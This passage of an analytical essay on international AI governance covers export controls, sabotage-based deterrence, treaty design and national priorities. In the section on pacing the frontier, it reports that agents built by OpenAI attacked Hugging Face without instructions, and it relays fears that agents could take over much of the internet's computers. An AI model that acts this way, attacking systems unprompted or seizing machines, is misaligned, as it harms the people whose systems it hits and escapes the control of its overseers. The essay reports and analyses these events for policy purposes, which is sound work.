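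Export controls also tend to weaken over time, because excluded countries develop substitutes and companies in the restricting countries want to sell. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Western club that had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that observers generally regard Wassenaar as very successful, so a looser club can still be useful. They were unsure how long the American controls on AI chips would work.

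Controls may also make the country that is behind less careful. A state with less computing power may feel it can't spare resources for safety work, especially if it feels threatened. And controls make cooperation harder, because the excluded country has reason to think its rival's talk of safety is a way to keep it behind.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. The paper called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

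The threat of sabotage is less likely to deter a builder when the project is worth more. Suppose a project costs 20 and would bring its builder 100. The builder will be deterred only if its rivals have more than an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If they notice 90 percent of projects in time and sabotage works 80 percent of the time, their chance is 72 percent, which is too low. A 72 percent chance would be enough if the project would bring only 50.

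The rivals must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose they would lose 100 if the project succeeded, so sabotage that works 80 percent of the time would save them 80 on average. If the sabotage also had a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which they would lose 1,000, their expected loss from war would be 100. That is more than they would save, so the builder could safely ignore their threats.

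Past attempts to sabotage nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 but only delayed its programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack hardened Iraq's determination. An AI project may be even easier to hide, because a data centre that trains a dangerous system can look like one that serves ordinary customers.

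Deterrence might also need its own rules. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building data centres away from cities and making clear which actions would provoke which response. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states could agree to keep large data centres visible and vulnerable, so that the threat to strike them stays credible. If states have to negotiate such arrangements, they still need an agreement even when they rely on deterrence.

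### Small clubs and two-country deals

Countries that trust each other can usually agree on more. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation on AI among economic and security allies, because wider groups have less in common. For limits on military AI, however, they think the United States and China have to agree first, since no broader agreement is possible without them.

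This is consistent with Poirier and Hoffman's finding that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects. The American-Soviet missile treaties also show that two rivals can agree on limits and check each other's compliance without a large organisation. A channel for warning each other about AI incidents, like the one the United States and China have agreed to set up, needs even less organisation.

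A coalition of allies cannot slow a race with a country outside it. Chatham House describes how the US-led coalition Pax Silica organises cooperation around secure supply chains and economic advantage instead of shared democratic values. Such a coalition could set safety standards for its members, but it was not designed to reassure China.

Mutual restraint between rivals needs an agreement that includes them, though probably not the whole world. Managing risks that could start anywhere requires much wider membership. Safety knowledge needs an institution mainly when results are sensitive or have to be comparable. A joint assessment needs the trust of several countries, which the International AI Safety Report has gained to some extent without a treaty. A rich country can share benefits by itself, but if it wants restraint in return, both sides need promises that will last.

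### The reward for cheating

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and when they apply. "Subnational" enforcement comes from companies, professions and other groups within a country. Rules can apply during a technology's development, its spread to new owners, or its use.

| | Subnational | National | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Professional limits on research, as at Asilomar | States cap a technology, enforce the cap at home and retaliate against states that don't | An international agency verifies limits |
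| **Spread** | Norms about what to publish | States agree to keep a technology within a club | One international body holds a monopoly |
| **Use** | Professional codes of good practice | National standards and licences | International rules that become part of national law |

Supporters argue that the enforcer has to be stronger when people gain more by cheating. Suppose that, on the same scale as the gains, disapproval from colleagues is a penalty of 2, and a national regulator's penalty averages 20 after allowing for the chance of escape. Disapproval would stop a researcher who could gain 1 by publishing a dangerous result, but only the regulator would stop a company that could gain 10 by skipping safety tests. Neither would stop a government that could gain 50 by building a dangerous weapon, because the government can order the regulator not to enforce the rule. Only other states could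 then impose a large enough penalty.

A club that limits the spread of a technology comes between national standards and verified limits. The tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first, so outsiders gain less by cheating and members have less to fear from them. Tracking goods across borders is also less intrusive than inspecting a rival's laboratories. But such a club, like the NPT, leaves its own members free to race each other.

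Verified limits become necessary if the race among the leaders is itself too dangerous. States usually hold rivals to a deal by threatening future retaliation, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that one breach involving advanced AI might give a state so much power that nobody could retaliate. Inspectors would then have to catch the cheating in time for other states to stop it. An international monopoly would go further by removing individual states' means of building such systems.

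This account convincingly explains why weak rules fail, but a need for strong institutions does not make states willing to accept them. The same large reward that makes an institution necessary also gives governments a reason to refuse inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that states may be most willing to accept limits while they are unsure who would win a race, because a state that is confident of winning has less reason to agree.

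AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that companies lead its development. Companies can't ignore the law as easily as states can, and even countries far behind in technology have fined Google billions of dollars. National standards may therefore achieve more in AI than they could have in the nuclear arms race. That advantage would disappear if governments took over the most advanced projects or protected their companies from the law.

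### What do institutions cost?

Institutions can do harm as well as fail, for example by giving false assurance when verification is weak. Critics most often say that they are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. The Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for global arms treaties, has produced no major treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. Chatham House says that the UN's search for consensus also tends to weaken agreements until every country can accept them.

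A treaty that is slow to negotiate can still allow some later decisions to be made quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can vote by qualified majority to tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could similarly fix its aims and let members update its technical limits. States might hesitate to accept this where the limits affected their security.

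Emergencies can also make governments act quickly. Chatham House thinks lasting AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating. Diplomats could draft rules in advance so that governments would not have to write them in a hurry.

Powerful members or companies can also capture an institution and run it for their own benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries to be especially wary of an international AI monopoly for this reason. Companies have a large advantage in money and expertise. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud computing companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. By comparison, Britain committed £100 million over two years when it founded its AI safety institute in 2023.

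Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks nobody should entrust Amodei with so much power, even if he is sincere.

The danger that companies will capture a regulator is a strong argument against letting them write or enforce the rules, but not a good one for having no rules, since companies would then decide everything themselves. To guard against this danger, an international body could pay its staff from compulsory fees, publish the reasons for its decisions and stop inspectors from moving straight into jobs at the companies they inspected. A company would also have to influence several governments instead of one, though that protection would be weak if one government dominated the body.

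Rules may also outlast the reasons for them. Institutions often reflect the balance of power at the time states created them. The permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, are still the five main victors of the Second World War or their successors. Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention the Collingridge dilemma, in which rules made early may address the wrong dangers, while rules made late may come after a technology has spread too widely to control.

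Regular reviews of an AI treaty are safer than an end date if the old rules stay in force until members agree on new ones. An end date would force states to reconsider the rules, but New START's limits lapsed without a replacement when that treaty reached its end date. With reviews, some outdated rules would survive, which seems acceptable where a gap could restart a race.

The last common objection is that a single set of rules prevents countries from learning by trying different ones. Kerry and colleagues prefer a network of many overlapping groups, partly because some will succeed where others fail. They compare it to the internet, which works without a central governing body. But they admit that the internet spread harmful information widely, and that engineers had to add security and privacy later.

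Countries can share aims without sharing rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. Turbov found that the bodies broadly agreed on what AI governance should achieve but differed on how to achieve it. To make AI transparent, for instance, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) tells governments to inform people when AI affects decisions about them, while the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) emphasises prior approval by officials.

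Turbov concludes that countries should ask whether each other's rules offer equivalent protection instead of demanding identical ones. This is sensible, but policy documents show what organisations say they want, not what their members do. National experiments are much more acceptable when the country that tries a bad rule suffers the consequences itself. If France protects its citizens' privacy better than the United States does, each can learn from the other, but if one country tries lax rules for dangerous pathogens, people in neighbouring countries may die.

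### Who puts which benefit first?

Supporters of international cooperation disagree about which benefits to put first, partly because some start with the largest danger and others with what governments will accept or who gets to decide.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) puts slowing the race first because he thinks the danger is growing faster than anyone's ability to control it. He came to this view because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because agents built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face without instructions. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

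He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now sees today's models as a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong.

His plan, however, starts with companies admitting evaluators rather than with a treaty. Democratic countries would then coordinate, and after that they would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. These steps could overlap, and he expects some to be much harder than others. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

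Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", but supporters of pacing mean different things by it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for slowing the release of new models while investment and research continue at full speed, just as drug companies can develop medicines freely but must test them before selling them. That would protect customers, but it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

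The US government puts managing AI incidents ahead of slowing AI development. Before meeting Xi in September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down, to keep the US lead over China.

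The White House's account of the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), fits this position because the AI plans it describes include no limits on development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. Washington can cooperate on these dangers without giving up its lead. Trump later spoke of "joint guardrails", which might go further.

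China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in September that the United Nations should have a central role in building a fairer system of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also welcomed talks with the United States as an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all".

Chinese commentators also suspect that American calls to slow down are meant to keep China behind. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead. A stronger UN would give China a forum where it has many friends and Washington cannot choose the members. But it would not necessarily mean stricter inspection. Chatham House thinks China cannot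 accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models and training methods.

Lower-income countries mostly put access first, according to Chatham House. They have few advanced AI companies and depend on the United States or China for technology, so many of them care more about affordable computing power and data than about slowing the AI race. Kerry and colleagues also describe these countries as eager to use AI for development.

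In its own statements, the African Union puts more weight on having a say. Turbov reports that in 2022 the Union called for Africans to set out their own philosophy, ethics and policies for AI. In 2024 it asked for global governance that would "reflect the perspectives of the Global South". A country that gets cheap access to a foreign model but has no influence over its rules would get only part of what the African Union wants.

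Groups of scientists from rival countries often put shared research first, as the Singapore Consensus does. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called for international funding for independent research on AI safety and verification. They also wanted agreements on how to prepare for AI emergencies.

Their main reason is that research can begin before governments trust each other, and better verification methods might later make stricter agreements possible. Scientists also stand to gain from more research funding, just as companies do from rules that favour them. That doesn't make the argument for research wrong, but a government has to decide whether it can wait for the results before trying to slow the race.
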